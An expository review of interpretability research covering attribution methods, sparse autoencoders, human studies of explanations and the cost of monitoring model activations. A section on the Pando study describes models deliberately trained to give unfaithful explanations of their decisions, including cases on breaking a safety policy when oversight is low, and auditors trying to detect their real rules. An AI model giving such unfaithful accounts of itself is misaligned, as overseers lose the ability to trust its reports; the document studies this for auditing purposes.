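A saliency map requires access to the network. For an image that the network labels as a husky, software works backwards from the husky score to compute its derivative with respect to each pixel. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 would raise the score by 0.03, the derivative is 3. The map shows pixels with large derivatives as bright spots. This takes only one backward pass, but a derivative describes very small changes, and a pixel may matter even if changing it slightly does nothing. Integrated gradients, a related method, addresses this by averaging each pixel's derivative along a path from a blank image to the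 real one, then multiplying the average by the pixel's total change. Like Shapley values, the results add up to the full difference between the two images' scores.

A saliency map shows which parts of an image affect a network's output, but not how the network uses them. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on one photograph of a dog. Publishing only the map for the correct label hides this problem.

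### Random weights and an impossibility theorem

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers. A map that reflects what the network has learned should then change drastically, but some methods produced much the same map as before. Rudin notes that saliency maps tend to highlight edges, which is likely one reason. A map that outlines a dog in a photo looks convincing, but a simple edge detector would outline the dog too.

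*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, lists further problems with attribution. Some attributions change when researchers transform the input in a way that has no effect on the model, and different methods can disagree substantially about the same prediction. The survey still recommends attribution for debugging and initial checks. Passing the random-weights test shows only that a map depends on the trained weights in some way.

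Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). It covers SHAP, integrated gradients and other methods that meet two conditions. The scores for a prediction must add up to the difference between that prediction and a baseline, and the scores for the sum of two models must equal the sum of each model's scores. For moderately flexible families of models, such as neural networks, these scores may be no better than random guessing for inferring how a prediction would change if the input changed.

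For example, suppose a lender's model uses only age, its average prediction is a 10% risk, and it predicts a 15% risk at age 30. The Shapley value of age for a 30-year-old is then 5 percentage points. It would still be 5 points whether the predicted risk at 31 was 12% or 18%, as long as the average stayed at 10%. So an applicant can't use the Shapley value to find out whether waiting a year would help.

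The theorem does not rule out that real networks have extra structure that makes attributions more informative. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on real data and tested attribution methods on two tasks. One was recourse, finding a change to the input that would improve the outcome. The other was detecting whether a model relied on a feature it should ignore. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on both tasks. Plain gradients, LIME and a smoothed version of gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

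The Shapley values in the loan example are still correct despite these results. They divide the gap between the model's output for this applicant and its average output, which is a different problem from predicting how changing a feature would affect the output. Plain gradients and LIME depend only on the model's behavior near the input, so they are better suited to questions about small changes.

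### Explaining a large model with a small one

LIME and Kernel SHAP can explain models that companies offer only through paid access, but they need many paid queries. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* that explaining 50 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o takes 50,000 queries and costs more than $100. They propose running LIME or Kernel SHAP on a small, cheap model and using the result to explain the large one. This relies on evidence that different language models often respond alike to similar inputs.

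Liu and colleagues use two checks to catch cases where a small model's explanations don't describe the large model. Before using a small model for a task, they compare its explanations with ones made directly from the large model on up to 50 inputs. They accept the small model only if a statistical test shows that its explanations have at least 90% of the fidelity of the direct ones. Fidelity is how often the linear model fitted as an explanation agrees with the large model on altered copies of the input. Then, for each new input, they check that both models give the same answer. If the answers differ, they generate the explanation directly from the large model.

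For GPT-4o, the cheap explanations reached over 90% of the direct explanations' fidelity at 9.5% of the cost, but the direct explanations' fidelity was itself below 100%. On long film reviews, for example, LIME explanations taken directly from GPT-4o had a fidelity of 78.4%. Those from the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5 had 70.9%, so they were wrong on about three in ten altered reviews. The 9.5% figure matches the results in which small models run on the user's own computer and are counted as free. At commercial prices, the best small models saved about 87% on average across the same tasks.

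Liu and colleagues also tested whether the explanations were good enough for practical tasks. In one test, they removed the least important worked examples from GPT-4o's prompts until its performance fell to 90% of the original. For school mathematics problems, they could remove 35.5% of the examples using the cheap explanations, 37.2% using direct explanations, and 25.3% by deleting at random. In another test, they planted bad examples in the prompts and used the explanations to find them. On one classification task, accuracy rose to 94.0% when they removed the examples flagged by the cheap explanations, and to 94.2% when they used direct explanations.

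This supports the view that a partial account can be enough for a stated purpose. But an explanation taken from Qwen is, in Rudin's terms, a summary of predictions. It can show only that Qwen and GPT-4o behave alike near a given input, not how GPT-4o computes its answer.

### Simplicity against fidelity

Another way to explain a whole model is to fit a small decision tree to its predictions. Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, point out that a simple tree may differ greatly from the model, while an accurate one may be too complex for people to use. They let the user choose, but first remove any tree that is both more complex and less accurate than another. Suppose trees with 3, 7 and 15 questions match the model on 80%, 78% and 90% of inputs. The tree with 7 questions would be removed because the one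 with 3 is simpler and more accurate. The other two are Pareto-optimal, which means neither can be improved on one measure without getting worse on the other.

Finding all such trees takes too long for large problems. Joshi and colleagues use a fast search to find good candidates, then a logic solver to check whether any tree scores slightly better. On several benchmarks, the results came close to those of slower methods that check every tree. The trade-off between performance and interpretability thus also applies to the explanation, where performance means agreement with the model.

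Sparse autoencoders face the same trade-off, because they must rebuild a layer's activations from only a few active features. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (sum of the feature strengths)

where h is the original activations, ĥ is the rebuilt version, and a larger λ leaves fewer features active and usually a worse approximation. To test how much the features miss, researchers run the language model on new text, replace h with ĥ at the chosen layer, let the later layers continue from there, and measure the rise in the model's loss.

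In 2024, OpenAI researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that this raised the loss to that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. Another group found that the same kind of substitution in the much smaller GPT-2 reduced performance by 10% when they trained the autoencoder on text from the task, and by 40% when they trained it on general text.

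*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives more recent figures for nine open models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the loss rose by 0.089, from 2.725 to 2.814, which means the probability of the correct next token fell by about 9% on average. Across the nine models, the loss rose by 0.080 to 0.238, which means the probability fell by 8% to 21%. A variant that handles the strongest direction in the activations separately reduced the increase by 44% for Qwen-2.5-7B, but by 11% or less for the other models. All nine models are small and fairly old, and the GPT-4 result is in different units, so these figures don't show whether the method has improved since 2024.

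Many papers report a more flattering number, the share of loss recovered. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines it as

(loss with zeros − loss with ĥ) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

where "loss with zeros" is the loss after replacing the layer's activations with zeros. A score of 1 means that substitution did no harm, and a negative score means that it was worse than using zeros. Zeroing a layer can be so destructive that nearly any approximation scores well. If it raised Llama's loss to 10, for example, the substitution above would score 98.8%.

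Errors also accumulate when researchers replace more of the model. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that replaced every MLP layer in an 18-layer model with the output of a related tool, a cross-layer transcoder. The altered model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. Researchers can force an exact match on a given prompt by copying the attention patterns from the original run and adding back the part of each layer's output that the transcoder missed. But this added part is unexplained, much like the remainder in Steerling-8B.

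A larger dictionary reduces the error, but one with a feature for every example would explain nothing. Large dictionaries may also split a useful concept into narrow ones. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a feature for words starting with S fails to respond to "short" because a separate feature responds to that word instead. Training the same autoencoder again from a different random start often reproduces fewer than half of its features. The substitution test detects neither problem, because it measures how much information the features keep, not whether their names are right.

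### Pando: explanations with a known answer

It is hard to check whether an explanation is correct when nobody knows how the model decides. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, to follow known, randomly chosen decision trees. Each copy reads ten facts about a case and answers yes or no, for example on whether to buy a car or break a safety policy. Its tree uses one to four of those facts.

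They also controlled what the models say about themselves:

- In the faithful condition, a model learns to give the true reason for its answer, such as that oversight is low and logging is off.
- In the unfaithful condition, it learns to give a confident reason based on facts that its rule doesn't use.
- In the no-explanation condition, it learns only to answer yes or no.

Another language model, GPT-5.1, then acts as an auditor and tries to work out the rule from ten cases with the model's answers and, in most versions, one extra source of information. It writes down its rule, and GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 new cases. The score is the share of the model's answers to the new cases that GPT-4.1 predicts correctly.

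The conditions matter because a tool that reads activations may seem useful even though simply asking the model would have worked as well. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on what such a tool can add:

0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

D is the ten answered cases, V is the model's own explanation, and W is the tool's output. A is the best accuracy any auditor could reach with the information in brackets. I is the information W gives about the model's answer Y to a new case X, beyond what D and V already reveal. If the explanation already settles the answer, I is zero and the tool can't help. Otherwise, the limit is loose. It allows a gain of five percentage points when I is only 0.005 nats, out of a maximum of 0.69 nats for a yes-or-no answer. It also assumes an ideal auditor who ignores useless information, while a real auditor can do worse with more to read.

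| Information in addition to the ten cases | No explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

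Asking the model worked best when its explanations were faithful. It made little difference when the model had not learned to explain itself, and was slightly worse than no extra information when the explanations were unfaithful. Gradients, which are used to make saliency maps, helped a little in every condition. Relevance patching, which passes credit backwards through the network using modified rules, helped more, adding 4.7 points without an explanation and 3.7 with an unfaithful one. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

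Relevance patching was better at showing which facts mattered than at recovering the whole rule. A standard score for naming the right facts rose from 61.6% to 78.4% in the no-explanation condition. But the auditor also had to find the thresholds, such as how high a risk score must be. With trees of four facts, every method predicted only 57% to 61% of answers. Relevance patching's advantage was largest, at about ten points, when the auditor had three answered cases instead of ten.

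A simple program without access to the models' internals did nearly as well. It was told only that the rule was a decision tree, and it predicted each new case by a vote among all the sampled trees that fitted the ten cases. It scored 77.1% without explanations and 78.5% with unfaithful ones, and the second score was almost the same as relevance patching's. Knowing what kind of rule to look for therefore helped about as much as access to the network, though an auditor of a real model wouldn't know the kind of rule in advance.

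Zhong and colleagues also gave an AI coding agent about 25 hours to build a better auditor. The agent tried 78 versions but improved on relevance patching by only one or two points and found no new source of useful information.

The experiment uses a small model, artificial rules and clearly labelled facts, so the tools that failed might still work elsewhere. The sparse autoencoders came from a public collection for Gemma 2 and had not been trained on the altered copies, so they may have lacked features for the planted rules. But Zhong and colleagues consider their setting easy. Real models may decide on grounds that are harder to name than ten labelled facts.

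### Decodable information and used information

To find out why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues examined the score each tool gave to each fact. For relevance patching, about 56% of the variation in scores was explained by whether the fact was part of the planted rule, and 3% by which fact it was. For the logit lens, the figures were 2% and 47%. The logit lens mostly showed that the model had read about, say, a car's colour, whether or not colour affected the answer. The autoencoder features were no better than chance at separating the facts in the rule from the rest.

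Probes raise the same problem. A probe can tell from a layer's activations whether a sentence is in the past tense, but later layers may never use that information. Sharkey and colleagues therefore advise treating a successful probe as a hypothesis about what the model uses, and testing that hypothesis by changing the activations. The problem matters less for a probe used only as a detector, since it can work with information that the model doesn't use.

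A probe's high accuracy may not even show that the information is meaningfully present in the model, because a powerful probe can learn patterns of its own. Control tasks check for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels. Suppose one probe scores 95% on the real labels and 60% on random ones, and a more complex probe scores 97% and 90%. The first gives better evidence that the information is present, because the second scores almost as well on random labels as on real ones.

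Amnesic probing tests whether the model uses the information by removing it. If the probe reads the property along a direction w, researchers replace the activations h with

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) · w

which deletes the part of h that lies along w. With h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). They then let the model continue and see whether its behaviour changes. A large change suggests that the model was using the property, although the deletion may also have removed something else. No change is hard to interpret, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

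Researchers can also test a probe by copying activations between runs. They run the model on one sentence in the past tense and one in the present, copy the part of the activations along the probe's direction w from the first run into the second, and check whether the output shifts towards the past tense. If it does, the model uses what the probe found, at least for the layer and sentences tested.

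Newer tools use a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. It is also uncertain whether these explanations describe the model. Barez and colleagues report that such a tool may reconstruct the original prompt from the activations and guess an explanation from the prompt. One 2026 study found that standard tests of these tools can be solved without access to the model's activations. In another, AI agents with the tools predicted a model's behavior in altered situations no better than agents that had only read its transcripts.

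## Studies of people using interpretable models and explanations

An accurate explanation doesn't help someone who misreads it. Whether a short decision tree is more interpretable than a random forest depends on what people can do with each, so researchers have to test both with people. Most of the accuracy comparisons between model families skipped this test and classified models as interpretable by their type.

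### Student grades and house prices

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) measured both accuracy and understanding on two policy problems. The first was to predict which students in Portuguese schools would fail, when the schools can offer special tutoring to only a quarter of students. The second was to predict which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, when tax assessors can inspect only a quarter of houses. The researchers trained three kinds of opaque model and four kinds of transparent model on records of 1,044 students and 21,613 houses.

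On both problems, the best opaque model classified 89% of cases correctly and the best transparent model 88%. The researchers also looked at the quarter of cases that each model ranked highest, because those would get tutoring or an inspection. For students, the best models of both kinds classified 77% of these cases correctly. For houses, the best opaque model classified 85% correctly and the best transparent model 78%.

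They then surveyed 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in real estate. Each person saw one opaque and one transparent model, in random order. The opaque model was a random forest, either alone or with a chart of SHAP values. The transparent model was a linear regression with its formula or a decision tree with its diagram. Everyone also saw how important each feature was to the model overall. For each model, participants were asked to predict the output for one student or house and name the model's most important feature.

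Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between transparent and opaque models on either task, and participants rated the transparent models as more confusing. Results also varied between the two transparent models, a linear formula and a tree. In the housing survey, 71 of the 84 people who saw the formula named the house's grade as the most important feature, as did most people who saw a random forest, but only 20 of the 76 people who saw the tree did. Bell and colleagues think people tended to pick a feature from the top or bottom of the tree diagram, despite clear information about which features were important.

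This is good evidence that a transparent model isn't automatically easier for people to understand. It is weaker evidence that transparent and opaque models are equally easy to understand, because each participant answered only one question per task about each model, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The opaque models were also less opaque than usual, since participants could find the most important feature by looking for the darkest row in a table. Participants never saw XGBoost, the best opaque model for houses. They saw a random forest, which was right about 78% of its top quarter, the same as the tree.

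### Seeing a model's weights

People may be able to predict a model's output without making better decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested both abilities in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression. The regression used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its weights or a black box. The versions gave the same prediction for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

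In the first experiment, about a fifth of the 1,250 participants estimated apartment prices without a model, as a comparison group. The rest guessed what a model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing their model's predictions. They also reported more confidence in their model than people with the eight-feature black box did in theirs, but they followed its predictions no more closely. For ordinary apartments, people in every group would have done better on average to copy the model.

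The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms the apartment had. The researchers therefore invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced. People who could see the model's weights, and so could have noticed this flaw, gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who saw the model as a black box. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices closer to the US median.

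This probably happened because the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. In a third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and showing them the weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, some participants were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Their estimates improved, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest having a separate program flag unusual cases and hiding the weights until a user asks for them, but they did not test this.

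The weights did help the researchers work out which apartments the model would misprice. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. Transparency may therefore be more useful to a developer looking for flaws in advance than to someone with a few seconds to judge one case.

These experiments also give a reason not to rely on what people say about a model. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (Swamy, 2025) presents InterpretCC, a network of specialised parts that uses only some of them for each input, which keeps its explanations short. Swamy reports that this doesn't reduce predictive performance. In a related study, 56 teachers evaluated explanations from models that are interpretable by design. Their opinions can show whether teachers find such explanations clear or useful, but not whether the explanations help them make better decisions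 about students.

### Measuring the team

When a judge or doctor makes the final decision with a model's advice, the relevant measure is the accuracy of that decision. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) defines complementary performance as a person and a model doing better together than either would alone. The paper warns that tests of whether people can guess a model's output may misrepresent how well the team performs.

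An experiment on a team of a person and a model measures the combined effect of the model, the person and how the advice is displayed. An explanation can raise the team's accuracy without changing the model's, and a team with a more accurate model can perform worse if people overrule the model at the wrong times. To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers must compare people who see the prediction and the explanation with people who see only the prediction. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) made this comparison and found that predictions tended to help people but that explanations brought no specific further benefit.

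The main meta-analysis of such experiments, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It uses Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

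Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). People with AI tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one example, the AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People classifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

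Neither measure differed significantly between experiments where the AI came with an explanation and those where it didn't. The experiments also varied in their tasks and participants, which could hide a modest benefit. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) addresses the question more directly, using 27 articles on classification tasks. In its comparison, which included 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance only slightly over AI support alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true gain may be smaller still. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it scored features, gave similar examples or described what would have changed the prediction.

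*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses two earlier experiments. In the one on detecting deceptive text, all three kinds of explanation reliably made people more accurate.

### Explanations from language models

Most of this evidence predates the wide use of language models, which can explain a prediction in fluent prose. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations work better. In the study, 320 people judged whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

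None of the explanations made people significantly more accurate than seeing the prediction alone. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. GPT-4o was right in only about 67% to 76% of cases, so following it indiscriminately led to many mistakes. An analysis not planned in advance suggested that the more persuasive explanations slowed people down and made them worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones.

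Better understanding may not change decisions either. Marusich and colleagues describe an earlier study in which prose versions of SHAP explanations greatly improved people's understanding of a model's reasoning but had no effect on how often their decisions agreed with the model's.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone. But the team tested many such associations without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they warn that studies with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways.

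### Short tasks without feedback

Participants in these experiments may have had too little chance to learn when an explanation signals a mistake. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the typical study, participants saw about 30 cases in one session, had no practice, and were never told the right answers.

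In studies with explanations where participants got no feedback, human-AI teams did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = −0.31). With feedback, teams seemed to do better than either alone (g = 0.30), but this estimate is based on only 24 results and is compatible with no benefit. None of the studies randomly assigned whether participants got feedback, so something else may explain the difference.

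The experiment by Marusich and colleagues is some evidence against the idea, because participants learned the right answer after every case and explanations still didn't help. But they judged only 26 cases, six of them for practice, and may have needed more. A loan officer who uses the same model for years might learn its weaknesses or stop reading the explanations. Studies that last less than an hour can't show which is more likely.

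### A theorem about people and interpretable models

Varshney, Khanduri and colleagues (2018), in *Why Interpretability in Machine Learning?*, offer a mathematical argument that interpretable models should make better partners. In their setting, a model and a person each have their own evidence about a yes-or-no question. The model computes how much more likely its evidence x would be if the answer were yes:

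Λ(x) = P(x | yes) / P(x | no)

It then sends the person one of k signals, depending on the size of Λ. The person combines the signal with their own evidence and decides. Varshney and colleagues treat a model as a black box if k = 2, because it can send only "yes" or "no". They treat it as interpretable if k is larger.

A medical example shows why extra signals can help. Suppose a model sends these signals to a doctor:

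| Signal | Chance if the patient is ill | Chance if the patient is healthy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong yes | 45% | 5% | 9 |
| Weak yes | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| No | 25% | 75% | 0.33 |

Before any evidence, illness and health are equally likely. The doctor's own examination then makes illness a quarter as likely as health. If the model outputs "yes" without indicating its strength, the likelihood ratio is 75/25, or 3. The combined ratio is 3/4, so the doctor should conclude that the patient is healthy. With the finer signals, a strong yes gives a combined ratio of 9/4, so the doctor should conclude that the patient is ill. A weak yes gives 1.5/4, so the doctor should still conclude that the patient is healthy. The doctor can therefore use the finer signals to tell when the model's evidence outweighs their own.

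The general proof uses a quantity called Chernoff information:

C = −log min Σ pⱼ^(1−λ) qⱼ^λ

Here pⱼ and qⱼ are the chances of signal j when the answer is yes and when it is no, and the minimum is over λ between 0 and 1. With n independent pieces of evidence, the lowest achievable error rate shrinks roughly like e^(−nC). Splitting a signal into parts with different ratios of pⱼ to qⱼ makes the sum smaller and C larger. In the medical example, C rises from about 0.14 with two signals to 0.19 with three. For a single decision, finer signals can't hurt an ideal user, who could ignore the extra detail, but they may not change the decision.

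The theorem depends on several strong assumptions:

- The person combines the evidence perfectly.
- Once the true answer is fixed, the person's evidence is independent of the model's.
- The probabilities are known exactly, so the interpretable model is as accurate as the black box. The theorem therefore can't show that a team would benefit from a transparent model that predicts less well.

The definition of interpretability is also very loose. Varshney and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network that outputs "90% likely" instead of "yes" would count as interpretable. The theorem is therefore better evidence for telling people how confident a model is than for showing them how it works.

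The apartment experiments don't test the theorem directly, because even the black box gave a price instead of a yes or no. They cast doubt on its assumption about people, because participants handled an odd apartment worse when they had more information about the model. In the experiment with GPT-4o, people who saw only the prediction had a two-level signal, and those who saw an explanation had more information. An ideal user would have done at least as well with the explanation and would have followed the AI more often only when that was likely to help. With explanations, participants followed the AI more often even when it was wrong. The theorem's independence assumption probably fails in both cases too, since people saw much the same facts as the model.

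Evidence on reporting confidence, which is closer to what the theorem covers, is mixed. Marusich and colleagues cite one of their earlier experiments, in which people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain a prediction was. But in the 2024 meta-analysis, showing the AI's confidence did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together.

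## Measured overhead of reading a large model's activations across processors

An explanation based on a large language model's activations requires software to collect those activations while the model runs. Measured slowdowns range from almost none to a job taking about nine times as long.

### Why activations are hard to collect

Engineers often divide every layer of a large model among several graphics cards, an arrangement called tensor parallelism. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), each layer of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 64 attention heads and 28,672 MLP neurons. With four cards, each one computes 16 heads and 7,168 neurons. The cards then add up their contributions, so all four have the same running total of 8,192 numbers per token. A tool that needs only this total can read it from one card, but a tool for studying individual heads or neurons has to collect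 pieces from all four. It also has to read the values quickly, because the cards soon reuse the memory.

Khatri (2026) explains in *Undercurrent* that serving many users at once makes it harder to read a model's activations. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, a single pass might process 300 tokens of one person's prompt and the latest token of each of 40 other people's answers in one table of numbers. The mix changes at every step, so a monitoring tool has to work out each time which rows belong to which user.

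A hook (code that copies a layer's output) may copy the right row but still record the wrong quantity. In vLLM's version of Llama, each layer passes on its MLP output and the running total separately, and the next layer adds them. A simple hook would record the MLP output instead of the running total. A probe trained on running totals would then give meaningless scores, possibly without any error message.

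These difficulties may help explain why so much research uses small models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

### The logit lens on a 70-billion-parameter model

The logit lens converts a middle layer's activations into word predictions. Desai, Huang and Zhu built their system to apply it to models that need several cards. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the lens in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. The lens works because each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total instead of replacing it, so activations tend to keep roughly the same meaning from layer to layer. When GPT-2 read "model with 175" in a description of GPT-3, where the next word was "billion",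 the lens showed "million" as an early guess, but the model's final prediction was a comma.

To use the lens, Desai and colleagues run the model only once instead of running it again for every layer, which is slow. For every new token, they save three sets of activations: the attention output, the MLP output and the output of the whole layer. When the text is complete, the software converts these activations into word scores in large batches and shows the user the most probable words at each layer.

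For a text of 1,500 tokens from LLaMA-3.1-70B, each set of activations takes up

1,500 tokens × 8,192 numbers × 80 layers × 2 bytes ≈ 1.97 gigabytes

or about 5.9 gigabytes for all three. Four 48-gigabyte cards have room for this alongside the model's 140 gigabytes of weights.

Word scores would take up much more space, about 31 gigabytes for a full set, because the model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. Converting one layer's activations into scores takes about a billion multiplications per token. Converting all 80 layers takes 84 billion, more than the roughly 70 billion needed to generate the token. Doing the conversion after generation ends does not reduce the number of multiplications, but batching makes them more efficient, and the model does not have to pause for them between tokens.

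### A 41-fold speedup without an unmonitored baseline

Desai and colleagues report that their system is up to 41 times as fast as a baseline on the same hardware, at about 25 tokens a second compared with 0.6. But the baseline reruns the model for each layer, which should take 30 or 40 times as long as a single run for a model with 30 or 40 layers. Avoiding the reruns could therefore account for nearly all of the speedup. The baseline ran out of memory on the 70-billion-parameter model, so there is no comparison at that size. Choi, Asif and colleagues (2023) had already released a system of the same kind, FlexModel, a package for studying models spread over several cards or computers.

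A company deciding whether to monitor its model needs to know how much faster the model would run without monitoring. Desai and colleagues conclude that their method causes no slowdown, but they do not report the speed of an unmonitored model. Their results for texts of 500 tokens suggest that something was slowing the smaller models down:

| Model | Weights the cards must read for each token | Reported tokens per second |
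|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8 GB | 27.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 16 GB | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 28 GB | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 GB | 16.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 140 GB | 20.0 |

When a model writes one answer at a time, it usually spends most of that time reading its weights from memory. The smallest model has far fewer weights to read, so it should be many times faster than the largest, but here it is only 1.4 times faster. The monitoring or the software that runs the model could be slowing it down, and only a run without monitoring could show which.

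The paper also contains errors that make its reported speeds less credible. The abstract gives a range of 20 to 100 tokens a second, but the tables show about 17 to 28. One caption still includes an instruction to replace dummy values. Another table gives results for steering (adding a vector to the activations to change what the model writes) at layers 35 and 62 of LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has only 32 layers. These errors don't affect the memory calculation, which anyone can check.

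### DMI-Lib's separate data path

Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compare monitored models with unmonitored ones in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*. They argue that ordinary hooks are slow because they interrupt the graphics card. A card runs fastest when it replays a recorded series of operations without waiting for the computer's main processor. A Python hook makes the card wait, and the card often waits again while the data is copied off it.

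Their system, DMI-Lib, gives the activations a separate path:

1. The recorded series of operations includes a step that copies the chosen activations into a reserved buffer on the same card.
2. A separate process on the main processor watches the buffer and moves its contents to ordinary memory while the card carries on.
3. Once the data has left the card, the software labels it by request, token and layer, and stores it in a database.

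When a model is split over several cards, each card has its own buffer and labels its own pieces of the activations. An analyst can join the pieces later, so the cards exchange no extra messages while the model runs.

Yu and colleagues first tested this on batches of 500 requests with three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on an H100 card. Reading seven points in every layer added 0.4% to 6.8% to the running time, or 3.6% on average. The standard hooks in PyTorch, the usual software for building neural networks, added 46.9% on average, and the research library NNsight added 62.3%. In a separate test on a smaller model, removing the buffer raised the overhead of generating a token from about 5% to 64%, which is good evidence that the separate path keeps the overhead low.

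On a moderately busy vLLM server that handled requests as they arrived, the overhead averaged about 6%. For example, Llama-3.1-8B took 7.3 milliseconds per token instead of 7.0.

Monitoring added 1.7% to 3.3% overhead with Qwen3-14B split across up to four cards. This is the most direct measurement of overhead across processors, but a 14-billion-parameter model fits easily on one H100. Yu and colleagues did not test a model that needs several cards, though the result may well hold for such models because the buffers work independently.

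### The choice of baseline

vLLM-Lens is a plugin that reads activations inside vLLM. Its developers tested it by recording one layer of a 30-billion-parameter model while the model answered 1,000 prompts. The plugin was about 20% slower than vLLM without any recording, but 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens, an older research library. The comparison with TransformerLens is useful to a researcher choosing between libraries, while a company already using vLLM would care about the 20% slowdown.

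The percentage overhead also depends on how fast the model runs without monitoring. If monitoring adds half a millisecond per token, it slows a 50-millisecond step by 1% but a 5-millisecond step by 10%. DMI-Lib's batch tests used Hugging Face's Transformers library, which the vLLM-Lens developers describe as roughly ten times slower than vLLM, so the low percentages in those tests may partly reflect slow software. The 6% measured on vLLM is a better guide for a commercial service.

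vLLM-Lens does work on very large models. Its developers ran three lie-detection probes on Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, spread over 16 H100 cards. The test covered 371 samples and took 4 minutes and 26 seconds. They do not give a time without the probes, so for the largest model in any of these tests the overhead is unknown.

### Limited bandwidth

Activations travel from the GPU to main memory over a link with limited capacity. One set of activations from LLaMA-3.1-70B is about 1.3 megabytes per token, so a link that carries 25 gigabytes a second could handle about 19,000 tokens a second. Generating text for a few users produces far fewer tokens per second than this. Reading prompts produces activations much faster because the model processes many tokens at once.

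Attention patterns, which show how strongly each token draws on each earlier one, take up even more space because their size grows with the square of the prompt's length. In a small model with 28 layers and 16 heads per layer, a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 448 million attention weights.

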